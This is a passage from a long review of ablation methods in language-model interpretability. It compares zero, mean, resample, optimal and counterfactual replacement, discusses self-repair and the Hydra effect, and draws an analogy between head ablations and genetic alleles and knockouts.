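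The researchers also tested the heads without ablation. For each of the three Name Mover Heads, they calculated what the head would write if it attended entirely to a given name. In more than 95% of cases, that name was among the five words the head promoted most, compared with less than 20% for an average head. This calculation needs no replacement value, so its support for the label "name mover" doesn't depend on the choice of average.

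Counterfactual ablation makes the comparison even more explicit. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026), a study of multiple-choice questions, says that the altered prompt "essentially defines the task". The study uses two kinds of altered prompt, one with a different letter for the correct option and one with different content. A component that carries only the letter would make a difference in the first comparison, and one that carries only the content would make a difference in the second. These experiments also reverse the direction of replacement. The researchers run the model on the altered prompt, insert some components' outputs from the original prompt, and measure how much of the original behaviour returns.

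### Deletion and spoofing

Li and Janson tried to find a replacement that would not depend on such decisions. They began by asking what the best performance was that the model could have achieved without the component. A replacement can do damage by deleting information about the current prompt that later components need. It can also insert false information, which they call "spoofing". The inserted value may belong to a different prompt, or it may be inconsistent with the rest of the model's activity in a way that never occurred in training.

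In the imaginary model, replacing the head's output with its output from the other kind of prompt spoofs the later step, which then gives the opposite answer. Replacing it with zero also spoofs the later step, because the head never writes zero. Replacing it with the mean, 10, deletes the information about the kind of prompt and favours neither answer.

Replacing a component's output with a value that does not depend on the prompt deletes everything the output contained about the prompt. Two such replacements delete the same information, so if one does more damage, deletion cannot explain the difference. Li and Janson attribute the extra damage to spoofing, and so prefer the constant that does the least damage. They also prove that no replacement chosen independently of the prompt can do less damage on average than this constant. A random replacement is a mixture of constants, so its average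 damage cannot be lower than that of the best one.

They tested the methods on the heads and neuron blocks of GPT-2 small, using the same task as Wang and colleagues. For counterfactual ablation, they used prompts with random names in place of the original ones. The table gives the rank correlation between each method's ranking of the components by importance and the ranking from counterfactual ablation, where 1 means the rankings are identical. The last column, calculated from their median ratios, compares the sizes of the effects.

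| Method | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation | Typical effect, as a multiple of the effect under optimal ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.590 | 9.0 |
| Mean | 0.825 | 3.0 |
| Resample | 0.828 | 5.6 |
| Optimal | 0.907 | 1 |
| Counterfactual | 1 | 1.1 |

If Li and Janson's argument is right, almost 90% of the damage from zero-ablating the median component is due to spoofing. Resample and mean ablation rank the components about equally well by this measure, although resampling does nearly twice as much damage.

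A high correlation with counterfactual ablation shows only that the two methods agree. Li and Janson consider counterfactual ablation the best earlier method where it can be applied, but they don't assume its results are correct. The altered prompt shares most of its words with the original, so the replacement value retains some information about the original. Counterfactual ablation also needs a suitable altered prompt, and for many behaviours nobody knows how to write one.

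Optimal ablation has a different weakness, which is that the best constant depends on how one measures error. In the imaginary model with 90% of prompts of the +1 kind, the best constant is 11 if one averages the errors and 10.8 if one averages their squares. Optimal ablation also estimates only how much the model loses without any of the component's information about the prompt. To test whether a head carries a particular piece of that information, such as which name came first, one still needs a counterfactual prompt.

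Later work has mostly reported which replacement it used, without settling on one method. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods of finding circuits, compares counterfactual, mean and optimal ablation, but evaluates the resulting circuits with counterfactual ablation. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) defines a circuit together with a rule for which outputs to replace and where the replacement values come from.

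### Removing the constant too

Some researchers still prefer zero ablation. Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, used it to study heads that become important when developers train a model to reason through mathematical problems. They explain the difference from mean ablation by splitting a head's output on a prompt *x* into two parts:

*a*(*x*) = *μ* + *δ*(*x*)

Here *μ* is the head's average output and *δ*(*x*) is its deviation from that average on this prompt. In the imaginary model, *μ* is 10 and *δ*(*x*) is *s*. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only *δ*(*x*). Zero ablation is therefore the right test of what happens when a head outputs nothing, as it would if an engineer deleted it to save computing time.

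Park and colleagues' results show why it is hard to conclude more than this. They zeroed three groups of heads in a model with 1.5 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) and tested it on problems from the AMC, a mathematics competition. The intact model scored 66.2. It scored 59.0 without the "reasoning heads", which had appeared in its circuits only after the new training, 53.0 without heads that had been in the circuits before that training but not after it, and 0 without heads from a circuit for answering trivia questions.

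On this evidence, the trivia heads are more necessary for mathematics than the reasoning heads. This may be because the trivia heads write something that later layers need on every prompt, but zero ablation cannot distinguish that from a contribution to mathematics. In a larger model of the same family, zeroing the trivia heads lowered the AMC score only from 81.9 to 79.5.

Park and colleagues also tried mean ablation in a pilot experiment with the smaller model. Removing five reasoning heads lowered the score from about 60 to about 50, and so did removing five heads from the older group. They considered the method too weak at telling groups of heads apart. Their prompts also varied so much in length and content that it was hard to find a suitable set to average over. But the lack of difference between the two groups may be real, and it would be a mistake to choose zero ablation because it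 separates them. Park and colleagues treat a large effect only as evidence that the model needs the heads under complete removal.

Mean ablation, in turn, can miss what a head contributes when that contribution is constant. Bhargav and Gu (2024), in *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers*, trained a three-layer transformer to continue sequences of numbers. They chose mean ablation because a head might do little except add a constant, such as 100, and zeroing it would then ruin the predictions even though its output did not depend on the input. When they replaced the outputs of the middle layer's heads with their averages, the model's mean squared error rose only from 0.0001 to 0.0002. They concluded that these heads hardly respond to the input and are comparatively less useful. The small rise roughly supports the claim that the heads hardly respond to the input,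 although the error did double. It does not show that they are less useful, because mean ablation leaves the constant in place and so cannot measure how much the model needs it.

Sometimes the choice makes little difference. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment on five heads in Llama-3.1-8B that are important for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Performance on GSM8K fell by about 41% under zero ablation and 36% under mean ablation, while performance on general tasks fell by 1% under both. Removing five random heads lowered the GSM8K result by about 6%. Most of the damage seems to come from losing information that varies between prompts. The study used zero ablation everywhere else, so the comparison shows that these five heads also matter under mean ablation, but not that a search using mean ablation would have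 found the same five.

### Zeroing the wrong numbers

Even "set the head's output to zero" can mean two things, because a researcher can zero numbers before or after the layer mixes its heads' outputs. In GPT-2 small, each of a layer's 12 heads produces 64 numbers. The layer joins these into a list of 768 and then mixes them, so each number it writes can contain a contribution from all 12 heads. To ablate one head, a researcher has to zero its 64 numbers before the mixing.

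In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) found existing code that zeroed 64 numbers after the heads' outputs had been mixed, which removes a little of every head in the layer but no head entirely. Huang ran both versions of the ablation on all 144 heads and found that their effects were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.057. The two versions had none of their five most important heads in common. Two researchers could therefore both report that they had zeroed a particular head, yet disagree about which heads matter, without either making a statistical error.

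Huang used the correct version to examine a simple copying task. The prompt lists four words and then repeats the first three, and the model should continue with the fourth. GPT-2 small gets 99.5% of these right, so removing a head could cause few mistakes even if the head matters a good deal. Huang therefore measured the logarithm of the probability the model gives the right word, which can fall even when the model's answer stays the same.

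Huang picked the top five heads on half of the examples and tested them on the other half. This guards against choosing heads that looked important by luck. Zeroing one of the five lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 on average, which means multiplying its probability by about 0.66. The average drop was 0.029 for random heads and 0.051 for other heads in the same layers. None of 1,000 random groups of five had as large an effect as the chosen group.

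The chosen heads therefore matter more than most heads do, but they are not necessarily heads for copying, because they might matter for every task. To check, Huang zeroed the same heads while the model did simple addition. The log-probability of the right answer fell by 0.273, only 0.139 less than it fell on copying. About 8% of the random groups showed a difference at least that large (*p* = 0.078). In a second run with more examples, the difference shrank to 0.056, and 27% of random groups matched it (*p* = 0.274). Huang concluded that the evidence does not establish that the heads are specific to copying in GPT-2. The heads chosen in DistilGPT2, a smaller related model, did pass this test.

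GPT-2 small never gets the addition problems right, so a drop in the probability of the correct answer may mean little. A task that it can do reasonably well would be a better control. Huang also notes that zeroing a head produces activity that never occurred in training, but did not repeat the experiment with mean or resample ablation. Four of the five heads are in the first two layers, where removing the constant part of a head's output could disturb nearly everything that follows, so part of the measured effect may come from the choice of zero.

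A larger study suggests that changing the replacement does not always remove the lack of specificity. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) looked for circuits of heads and neuron blocks in five models, for six tasks such as addition, logic and the task with two names. For most tasks, zeroing the task's own circuit did more damage than zeroing a random set of the same size and composition. But zeroing another task's circuit did about as much damage as zeroing the task's own. The difference in accuracy was 0.7 percentage points with one method of choosing the components and 5.4 with another. Li and Subramani reached the same conclusions with mean ablation.

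Li and Subramani measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of shared components divided by the number that appear in either. Two methods of choosing components produced circuits for the same task with an overlap of 0.23, while one method produced circuits for two different tasks with an overlap of 0.56. By this measure, the components found depended more on the method than on the task.

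Circuits of single neurons were much more specific. Ablating a task's own neurons hurt performance on that task far more than ablating another task's neurons. But with one of the methods, the neurons that appeared in the circuits for at least half of a task's examples made up only about 4% of a typical example's circuit. So the claim that a neuron is for addition may be true for some sums and not for others.

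### Singular and plural

Zero seems a more natural replacement for a feature than for a head, because a sparse autoencoder uses only a few of its features at a time, so each one is usually zero. Researchers can test whether this makes the choice of replacement less important by using grammatical agreement, since they can change "is" to "are" by changing only the subject.

Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, studied single units of a model's internal activity rather than an autoencoder's features. They used pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, covering 67 grammatical patterns, including subject–verb agreement. For each pattern in each of seven models, they found the 1% of units whose activity differed most between the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. They ablated these units and measured how much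 less often the model preferred the grammatical sentence in new pairs.

| Units ablated | Drop in accuracy, zero ablation | Drop in accuracy, mean ablation |
|---|---|---|
| The 1% that respond most to the pattern | 7.61 points | 7.88 points |
| A random 1% | 1.68 points | 5.82 points |

The effect of the selected units hardly depends on the replacement, but their advantage over random units falls from 5.9 points to 2.1. The choice of replacement therefore matters a great deal for the second row, which indicates whether these units are more important for the pattern than others are. Someone who reported only the first row would conclude that the choice did not matter.

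In five of the seven models, the drops under the two methods were almost perfectly correlated across patterns (0.988 to 0.999). Average activity in those models is close to zero, so replacing activity with zero is nearly the same as replacing it with the mean. The correlation was 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT2-XL, where the averages are often well away from zero. The five close matches therefore don't show that the methods agree in general.

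Kryvosheieva and colleagues also found that subject–verb agreement shares many of its units with other kinds of agreement, such as that in "this book" and "these books". Calling one of these "a unit for subject–verb agreement" may therefore be too narrow, even when ablation shows that the unit makes a difference to subject–verb agreement.

*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) identifies a head in Pythia-1B that carries information about whether the subject is singular or plural to the place where the verb will appear. To justify leaving out the heads' processing of the subject at its own position, the study replaced that contribution with its average. The model's preference for the right verb form fell by 1.5%, from 3.48 to 3.43. This is good evidence that the contribution carries little information that varies between sentences. But averaging preserves whatever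 is the same in every sentence, so the test can't show whether that part matters.

*Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a head that links a "plural noun" feature at the subject with a "say a plural verb" feature at the end of the text. The researchers used an autoencoder to break the numbers that help determine where this head attends into 1,024 features. When they ablated these features one at a time, 113 of them (11.04%) weakened the link by more than half, but when they ablated 1,024 random directions, 11.62% of those did too. Without this comparison, the 113 features might have looked like features for grammatical number. The researchers concluded instead that the autoencoder had failed to find the feature they were looking for.

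Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, give the clearest comparison of replacement values for features. They ranked each autoencoder's features by how much zeroing them worsened the model's predictions of Wikipedia text. To test whether the top 50 could be used to change a verb, they selected five of them and replaced their values with those from a sentence whose subject was plural instead of singular, or vice versa. They counted the experiment as a success if the model switched between "is" and "are" with these values, and did not switch when the values came from a sentence in which only some other noun had changed.

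The success rate was 0% in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B with the features that zero ablation ranked highest. Setting these features to zero changed the models' predictions a lot, but setting them to their values for a subject of the other grammatical number made no usable difference to the verb.

Delisle and Tan trace the problem to a single direction that dominates the activity of many models. In the middle of GPT-2, it accounts for 97% of the variance. An autoencoder can reproduce this direction with one feature that points along it, or with several that point partly along it and partly sideways, if the sideways parts cancel out. If a researcher zeroes one of these features, the remaining sideways parts no longer cancel, and the model's predictions get worse. Delisle and Tan reproduced 88–100% of the damage in four models by removing only the sideways part of each top feature, so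 most of the damage came from how the autoencoder had divided up the dominant direction.

The division also changes from one autoencoder to the next. When Delisle and Tan trained another autoencoder on the same GPT-2 data from a different random start, 47 of the 50 most important features had no close match in the new autoencoder. In the five most affected models, between 19 and 27 of 50 randomly chosen features would have had no close match.

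After they excluded from the ranking the features aligned with the dominant direction, the success rate on verbs rose to 9.0% in GPT-2, 31.9% in Pythia-1.4B and 4.2% in Qwen-2.5-7B. In Gemma-2-2B, where the dominant direction is weaker, the rate was about 64% with or without this exclusion. The corrected rates are still low in two of the models, but the ranking measured damage to predictions in general, so a feature that matters only for agreement might not rank near the top.

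Delisle and Tan also tested whether the problem came from setting activations to zero, by ranking the features again with replacement values drawn from each feature's own activity. Only 4.0% of GPT-2's top 50 features had a match in another autoencoder when they replaced the value at every position in the text, compared with 83.0% when they replaced it only where the feature was already active, and only with other active values. Both procedures are called resample ablation. The second did not solve the problem in every model, since the figure for Pythia-1.4B was only 27.5%.

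## How far does the comparison between alleles and ablations hold?

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe removing an attention head as "loosely similar" to a genetic knockout. They studied induction heads, which continue repeated patterns. If "Mr Dursley" appears in a text and "Mr" appears again later, an induction head attends to the word that followed the first "Mr" and makes "Dursley" more probable. They suspected that these heads account for most in-context learning, which they measured by how much better a model predicts the 500th token (a word or piece of a word) in a text than the 50th. To test this, they set one head's output to zero at a time. In small models without neuron blocks, almost all in-context learning seemed to come from the induction heads.

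Olsson and colleagues mention the knockout only in passing. The fuller comparison in this table extends their remark and does not come from the interpretability literature.

| Part of a difference-making claim | Genetics | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| The state *c* | The allele | The head's normal output |
| The alternative *c\** | The alternative allele | The replacement value |
| The internal setting | The partner allele and genetic background | The rest of the network |
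| The external setting | The environment | The prompts |
| The outcome | A trait | A behaviour, such as the probability of a word |

The comparison holds well enough to explain why two researchers can disagree about an attention head without either being wrong, just as two geneticists can disagree about the apricot allele. It holds less well in three other respects.

An allele stays the same in every environment, but a head's output changes with the prompt. The head's parameters stay the same, so one could match the allele with those instead. Zero ablation would still fit, because a head writes nothing if the parameters that produce its output are zero. Mean ablation would fit too, since a head could have parameters that make it write the same constant every time. Inserting the head's output from another prompt would not fit, because that output depends on a prompt the model has not been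 given.

Ablations also differ from knockouts in timing. A knockout mouse usually lacks the gene from conception, so its body develops without that gene. Researchers ablate a head after training, when all the other heads have already developed alongside it. This is more like injuring an adult brain, and Olsson and colleagues also compare their approach to studying patients with brain injuries. Training a new model without the head would be closer to a knockout.

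Finally, sexual reproduction keeps pairing alleles with different alleles and placing them in new genetic backgrounds, whereas a head has only worked in the network it was trained in. A replacement value from another prompt may be ordinary on its own but may never have occurred together with the activity that the current prompt produces in the rest of the network.

### Natural variants and knockouts

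Alternative alleles often occur in nature. Even the white allele, which has no detectable effect on pigment, appeared in Morgan's flies without anyone designing it. But a head's output may never be zero in normal use. In the imaginary model, the head that writes 10 + *s* writes only 9 or 11.

Zero ablation is the closest to a knockout, because the head contributes nothing. Counterfactual ablation is the closest to a natural variant, because the head writes the replacement value on some other prompt. Mean ablation is harder to match. Its nearest genetic counterpart would be an allele that makes the same average amount of its product in all conditions, and the head may never write that average value. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) treats zero and mean replacement as different doses of one intervention and marks which doses fall within the normal range.

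A network can also have something like a hypomorph, an allele that does its usual job less well. Engineers often compress models by storing each parameter with fewer digits. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) did this to selected heads in the model Pythia-410M, using 4 bits per parameter and a deliberately poor conversion. The heads still worked but contributed less.

### Which interventions are normal?

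The philosopher Marcel Weber proposed a way to decide which alternatives matter in biology. In *Causal Selection vs Causal Parity in Biology* (2017), he asked what sets genes apart from other causes and found Waters's answer incomplete. The precursors of red blood cells make only one protein, haemoglobin, so differences in DNA account for no differences among the proteins in such a cell. But biologists describe the role of its DNA just as they do in other cells.

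Causal specificity is not unique to DNA either. A cell makes a protein by reading messenger RNA, a working copy of the gene, three bases at a time. Molecules called transfer RNAs match each triplet to an amino acid. One could produce almost any protein by changing the messenger RNA, or by keeping it the same and swapping the transfer RNAs at each step.

Weber replies that the second possibility is irrelevant to biology, and borrows an example from the philosophers Christopher Hitchcock and Joshua Knobe. A student who failed a test would have avoided the bad mark if she had not stayed out drinking. She would also have avoided it if a lion had eaten her teacher, but that is not worth considering. In biology, Weber thinks the relevant interventions are the "biologically normal" ones, which meet two conditions:

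- Natural processes, such as mutation or copying errors, could also bring the change about.
- The organism or cell can survive the change.

Replacing one messenger RNA usually meets both conditions. New transfer RNAs would also alter the cell's other proteins, which would kill the cell. An experimenter might avoid this by changing the transfer RNAs for one protein only and then removing them, but no natural process does that. Weber concludes that DNA and messenger RNA have by far the most specific effect on a protein's sequence among the causes that normal interventions can change.

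Li and Janson also wanted to exclude misleading comparisons in arguing for optimal ablation, but their rule selects a replacement by its results, whereas Weber's selects one by its origin. In the imaginary model, the constant that does the least damage, measured by squared error, is 10. A rule modelled on Weber's would exclude 10, because the head never writes it, and would allow only 9 or 11. But writing 9 in place of 11 spoofs the later step, which Li and Janson's rule is designed to avoid.

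Which rule is better depends on the purpose. Optimal ablation measures the effect of losing the head's information about the prompt, while a Weber-style replacement measures the effect of the head's ordinary variation.

Weber's conditions are for choosing which causes to cite in an explanation. They don't determine which causal claims are true, so failing them is no reason to discard a result. Many knockouts fail the second condition because they kill the organism, but they still show that the organism cannot live without the gene.

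### The Hydra effect

Whatever the replacement value, later parts of the network respond to it. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, measured this response in a 32-layer model with 7 billion parameters from the Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. For each prompt they looked at the logit of the model's preferred answer, which is the score from which the model calculates a word's probability. They compared two quantities:

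- The direct effect of a layer is what its own output adds to the logit, with everything else held fixed.
- The total effect is how much the logit changes when researchers replace the layer's output and let later layers respond.

In most layers, ablation did less damage than the direct effect suggested. It should have done at least as much, since it also deprives later layers of information. In one example, when McGrath and colleagues ablated the attention heads of layer 18, those of layer 20 contributed more than they had in the intact model. The researchers named this after the Hydra, the mythical monster that grew new heads when one was cut off.

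Some of the later neuron blocks also changed. They normally lower the score of the model's preferred word, and they lowered it less when a layer that had been raising it was ablated. In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score. At layer 23, the direct effect of the ablated layer accounted for 92% of the variance in the size of the response.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same pattern when they ablated single heads on ordinary text. If a head adds 0.5 to the logit of the right word but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, they count the other 0.3 as self-repair. They found some self-repair for many heads in later layers, but the amount varied greatly from one word to the next. Sometimes the model did better without the head.

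Part of this repair involves no other head. Before a model calculates its logits, it divides its activity by a number proportional to the activity's overall size, a step called normalisation. Removing a head usually makes the activity smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and everything that remains counts for more. Rushing and Nanda express the change as:

Δlogit = (*S*/*S′* − 1) × logit + (*S*/*S′*) × ΔDE

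*S* and *S′* are the divisors before and after ablation, and ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect. Suppose the logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and ablation shrinks the divisor so that *S*/*S′* is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so the 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the head's contribution. If the head contributed only 0.2, ablating it would raise the logit by about 0.1.

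Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation may account for 30% of self-repair. How often it contributes depends on the replacement value. They examined a head in the last layer of Pythia-160M on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. The normalisation divisor shrank on 100% of these tokens with zero ablation, 98.75% with mean ablation and 90.66% with resample ablation.

Later work has traced more of the response to particular components. *Interpretability in the Wild* had already reported backup heads, which start promoting the right name after researchers ablate the Name Mover Heads. *Copy Suppression* (2023) found that two other heads, which normally suppress the name movers' answer, explain 39% of the self-repair because they suppress it less when the name movers are ablated. In the larger GPT-2 XL, *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* measured 0.97 logits of repair after ablating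 ten heads. Of this, 0.51 came from increased contributions by components other than the heads that suppress copying. The repair also occurred in Pythia-410M when the researchers only compressed heads, so it is not just a response to unnaturally setting a head's output to zero.

*Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) tested whether a network compensates this way for any disturbance of the same size. It compared ablations in an image model with equally large disturbances that were unrelated to what the ablated block had computed. The compensation depended on the content of the disturbance, not its size.

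"Repair" may still be the wrong word for some of this compensation. According to *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, components already oppose each other in the intact model. If one head pushes an answer up and a later head pushes it down in proportion, removing the first also removes most of the downward push, without any component having to detect damage or take over the first head's job.

### What a null result shows

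If ablating a head has no effect on a behaviour, the model does not need that head for the behaviour under the conditions tested: that replacement value, those prompts, and later components free to respond. The head may still contribute to the behaviour in the intact model. McGrath and colleagues warn against treating a weak effect as a sign that a component is unimportant, and suggest that important components may even be more robust to ablation.

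Genetics has close parallels. When the gene TSO1 is disabled, other loci hide the effect on flowers. In PKU, the diet that follows newborn screening hides most of the effect of the damaged alleles.

Researchers measure the direct effect of ablating a component by holding later components at the values they had in the intact model, and the total effect by letting those components change. Some experiments fall between the two. Olsson and colleagues, for example, removed a head's contribution to what later heads wrote but kept those heads' attention patterns as they were in the intact model.

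One way to find hidden contributions is to remove several heads at once, as geneticists disable two genes in a double knockout. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tested whether a ranking of 141 heads in GPT-2 small would pick out eight known backup heads. Ranking the heads by the effect of ablating each one alone in the intact model gave a backup head about a 60% chance of placing above a randomly chosen other head, compared with 50% for a random ranking. Removing the three main name movers first, and then ranking the heads by how much their importance grew, raised that chance to 94%.

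Another way to test a head is to keep it and remove the others, as *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) did in the second layer of a transformer. The model performed about as well with only one strong induction head in that layer as it did with every head except that one. Removing the head had made it look dispensable, but it could produce much of the model's performance alone. Redundancy also varies between models. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026), ablating the five strongest induction heads removed as little as 3.6% of one model's gain from repetition and as much as 63.7% of another's.

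A clear effect can be misleading too. Olsson and colleagues found that ablating most of the other heads seemed to improve in-context learning. They attribute this to the damage making ordinary predictions worse, which left more for the model to gain from context. It would be odd to conclude that those heads are "for" preventing in-context learning, although by this measure their presence does reduce it.

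### Why did training form the head?

For Kaplan and Pigliucci, whether an allele is "for" a trait depends on why selection has kept it. By the same standard, calling a head "for" a behaviour would require evidence that its contribution to that behaviour explains why training formed or kept it. Training involves no reproduction or competing organisms, but it does favour effects that reduce the model's prediction error, so a head may have its present parameters because of what they contributed.

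Olsson and colleagues followed 34 models through training. In models with more than one layer, in-context learning rose abruptly from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 nats (a unit of prediction error) between roughly 2.5 billion and 5 billion tokens of training, and induction heads formed over the same period. One-layer models developed no induction heads and little in-context learning. But both changes could have a common cause. For instance, the models might have been learning to combine layers in general, which would help many abilities at once.

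The researchers therefore changed the architecture. An induction head needs information about the word before the one it attends to, and it normally gets this from a head in an earlier layer. The change let a single head use the preceding word directly. One-layer models then developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it sooner. Because the researchers made the change before training began, this experiment resembles a mutation more closely than an ablation does.

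It shows that making induction heads easier to form changes when in-context learning appears. It is less direct evidence that the heads form because they help with prediction. A more direct test would vary how much they help, perhaps by training models on text in which earlier patterns don't help predict later ones. Tom Lieberum, who looked for induction heads in public models and commented on the paper, suspected that how much context a model needs to form them depends on how useful induction is for the data.

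Evidence about why a head formed may not explain why training kept it. Olsson and colleagues consider their case stronger for the moment when induction heads appear than for the end of training, because much could change in between without changing the in-context learning score. In their small models without neuron blocks, ablating the heads continued to reduce in-context learning until training ended. They had no such ablations for their large models.

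Backup heads are a harder case. McGrath and colleagues point out that nobody ablates a model in normal use, so protection against ablation seems to waste parameters. Wang and colleagues had suggested that this protection comes from dropout, a training method that switches off parts of the network at random, but the Chinchilla model was trained without dropout. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training occasionally breaks a component, which would make backups useful. Rushing and Nanda discuss another speculative possibility, that successive layers gradually refine one prediction and compensate for each other as a by-product. If so, the compensation would be a side-effect in Haig's sense, and "backup head" would describe what the head does after an ablation without explaining why it exists.

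### What causal claims should state

Two position papers from 2026 argue that interpretability researchers should be more explicit about causal claims. In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) say researchers should specify the exact quantity each claim is about, the interventions that would measure it, and the rival explanations that the evidence cannot distinguish. They use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's three levels of causal question. The lowest level concerns whether two things occur together, the next what happens when someone changes one of them, and the highest what would have happened in a particular case had something been different.

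In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues compared the level of each paper's evidence with the level its wording suggested. About half the claims could be read as stronger than the evidence. For example, researchers who had shown that changing some components alters a behaviour would call those components "the circuit" for it, although other components might do the same job. Joshi and colleagues inferred the strength of a claim mostly from verbs such as "encodes", which researchers in the field may use only out of habit, and they do not conclude that the findings are unreliable.

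They also regard claims about particular cases as very hard to verify. That seems too pessimistic for claims about a single prompt. A researcher can run the same prompt with and without the ablation and compare the answers exactly, whereas a doctor cannot rerun a patient's life with another allele. The researcher still has to choose which replacement value to use and which later components to hold fixed. Joshi and colleagues rightly say that a claim has to specify those components.

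Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, published that May, concentrate on unstated assumptions. An experiment that replaces a head's output assumes, for instance, that the replacement does not activate a parallel pathway that was dormant before. The Hydra effect shows how this can fail. They audited ten well-known papers, chosen to cover four kinds of method, with one person doing the coding:

| Question | Result in ten papers |
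|---|---|
| Is there a section on the assumptions behind the causal claim? | None had one, 6 discussed some assumptions, 4 stated none |
| Is there a test that could show an assumption to be false? | None had one, 3 had a partial check |
| Does a measure of success stand in for the assumptions? | 5 yes, 3 partly, 2 no |

Two people then coded 30 papers and again found no section on assumptions. They judged that 19 or 26 of the papers, depending on how disagreements were resolved, used a measure of success in place of assumptions. But they read only abstracts and basic details such as the title and venue, so they could not tell whether the body of a paper had such a section. They also agreed only weakly about whether an abstract disclosed assumptions (kappa 0.26, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The smaller audit covered the main text and is better evidence on this point, though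 its ten hand-picked papers cannot show how common the problem is.

Lin and Liu ask authors to say in the abstract whether a claim is causal, name the strategy that supports it, list the assumptions, test or at least probe them, and explain what would change if they failed. These demands are reasonable, but they are general. For a claim that a head is "for" a behaviour, the comparison with alleles suggests a more specific list:

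- the model, the head, and the point in the computation where the researcher changes its output
- the replacement value, and the prompts it comes from if it is not zero
- the prompts on which the researcher measures the effect
- the behaviour, the alternative to it, and how the researcher measures the difference
- which other components stay fixed and which can respond
- the size of the effect, compared with the effect of ablating other heads and with the same head's effect on other tasks
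- evidence from training, if "for" is meant to imply a function
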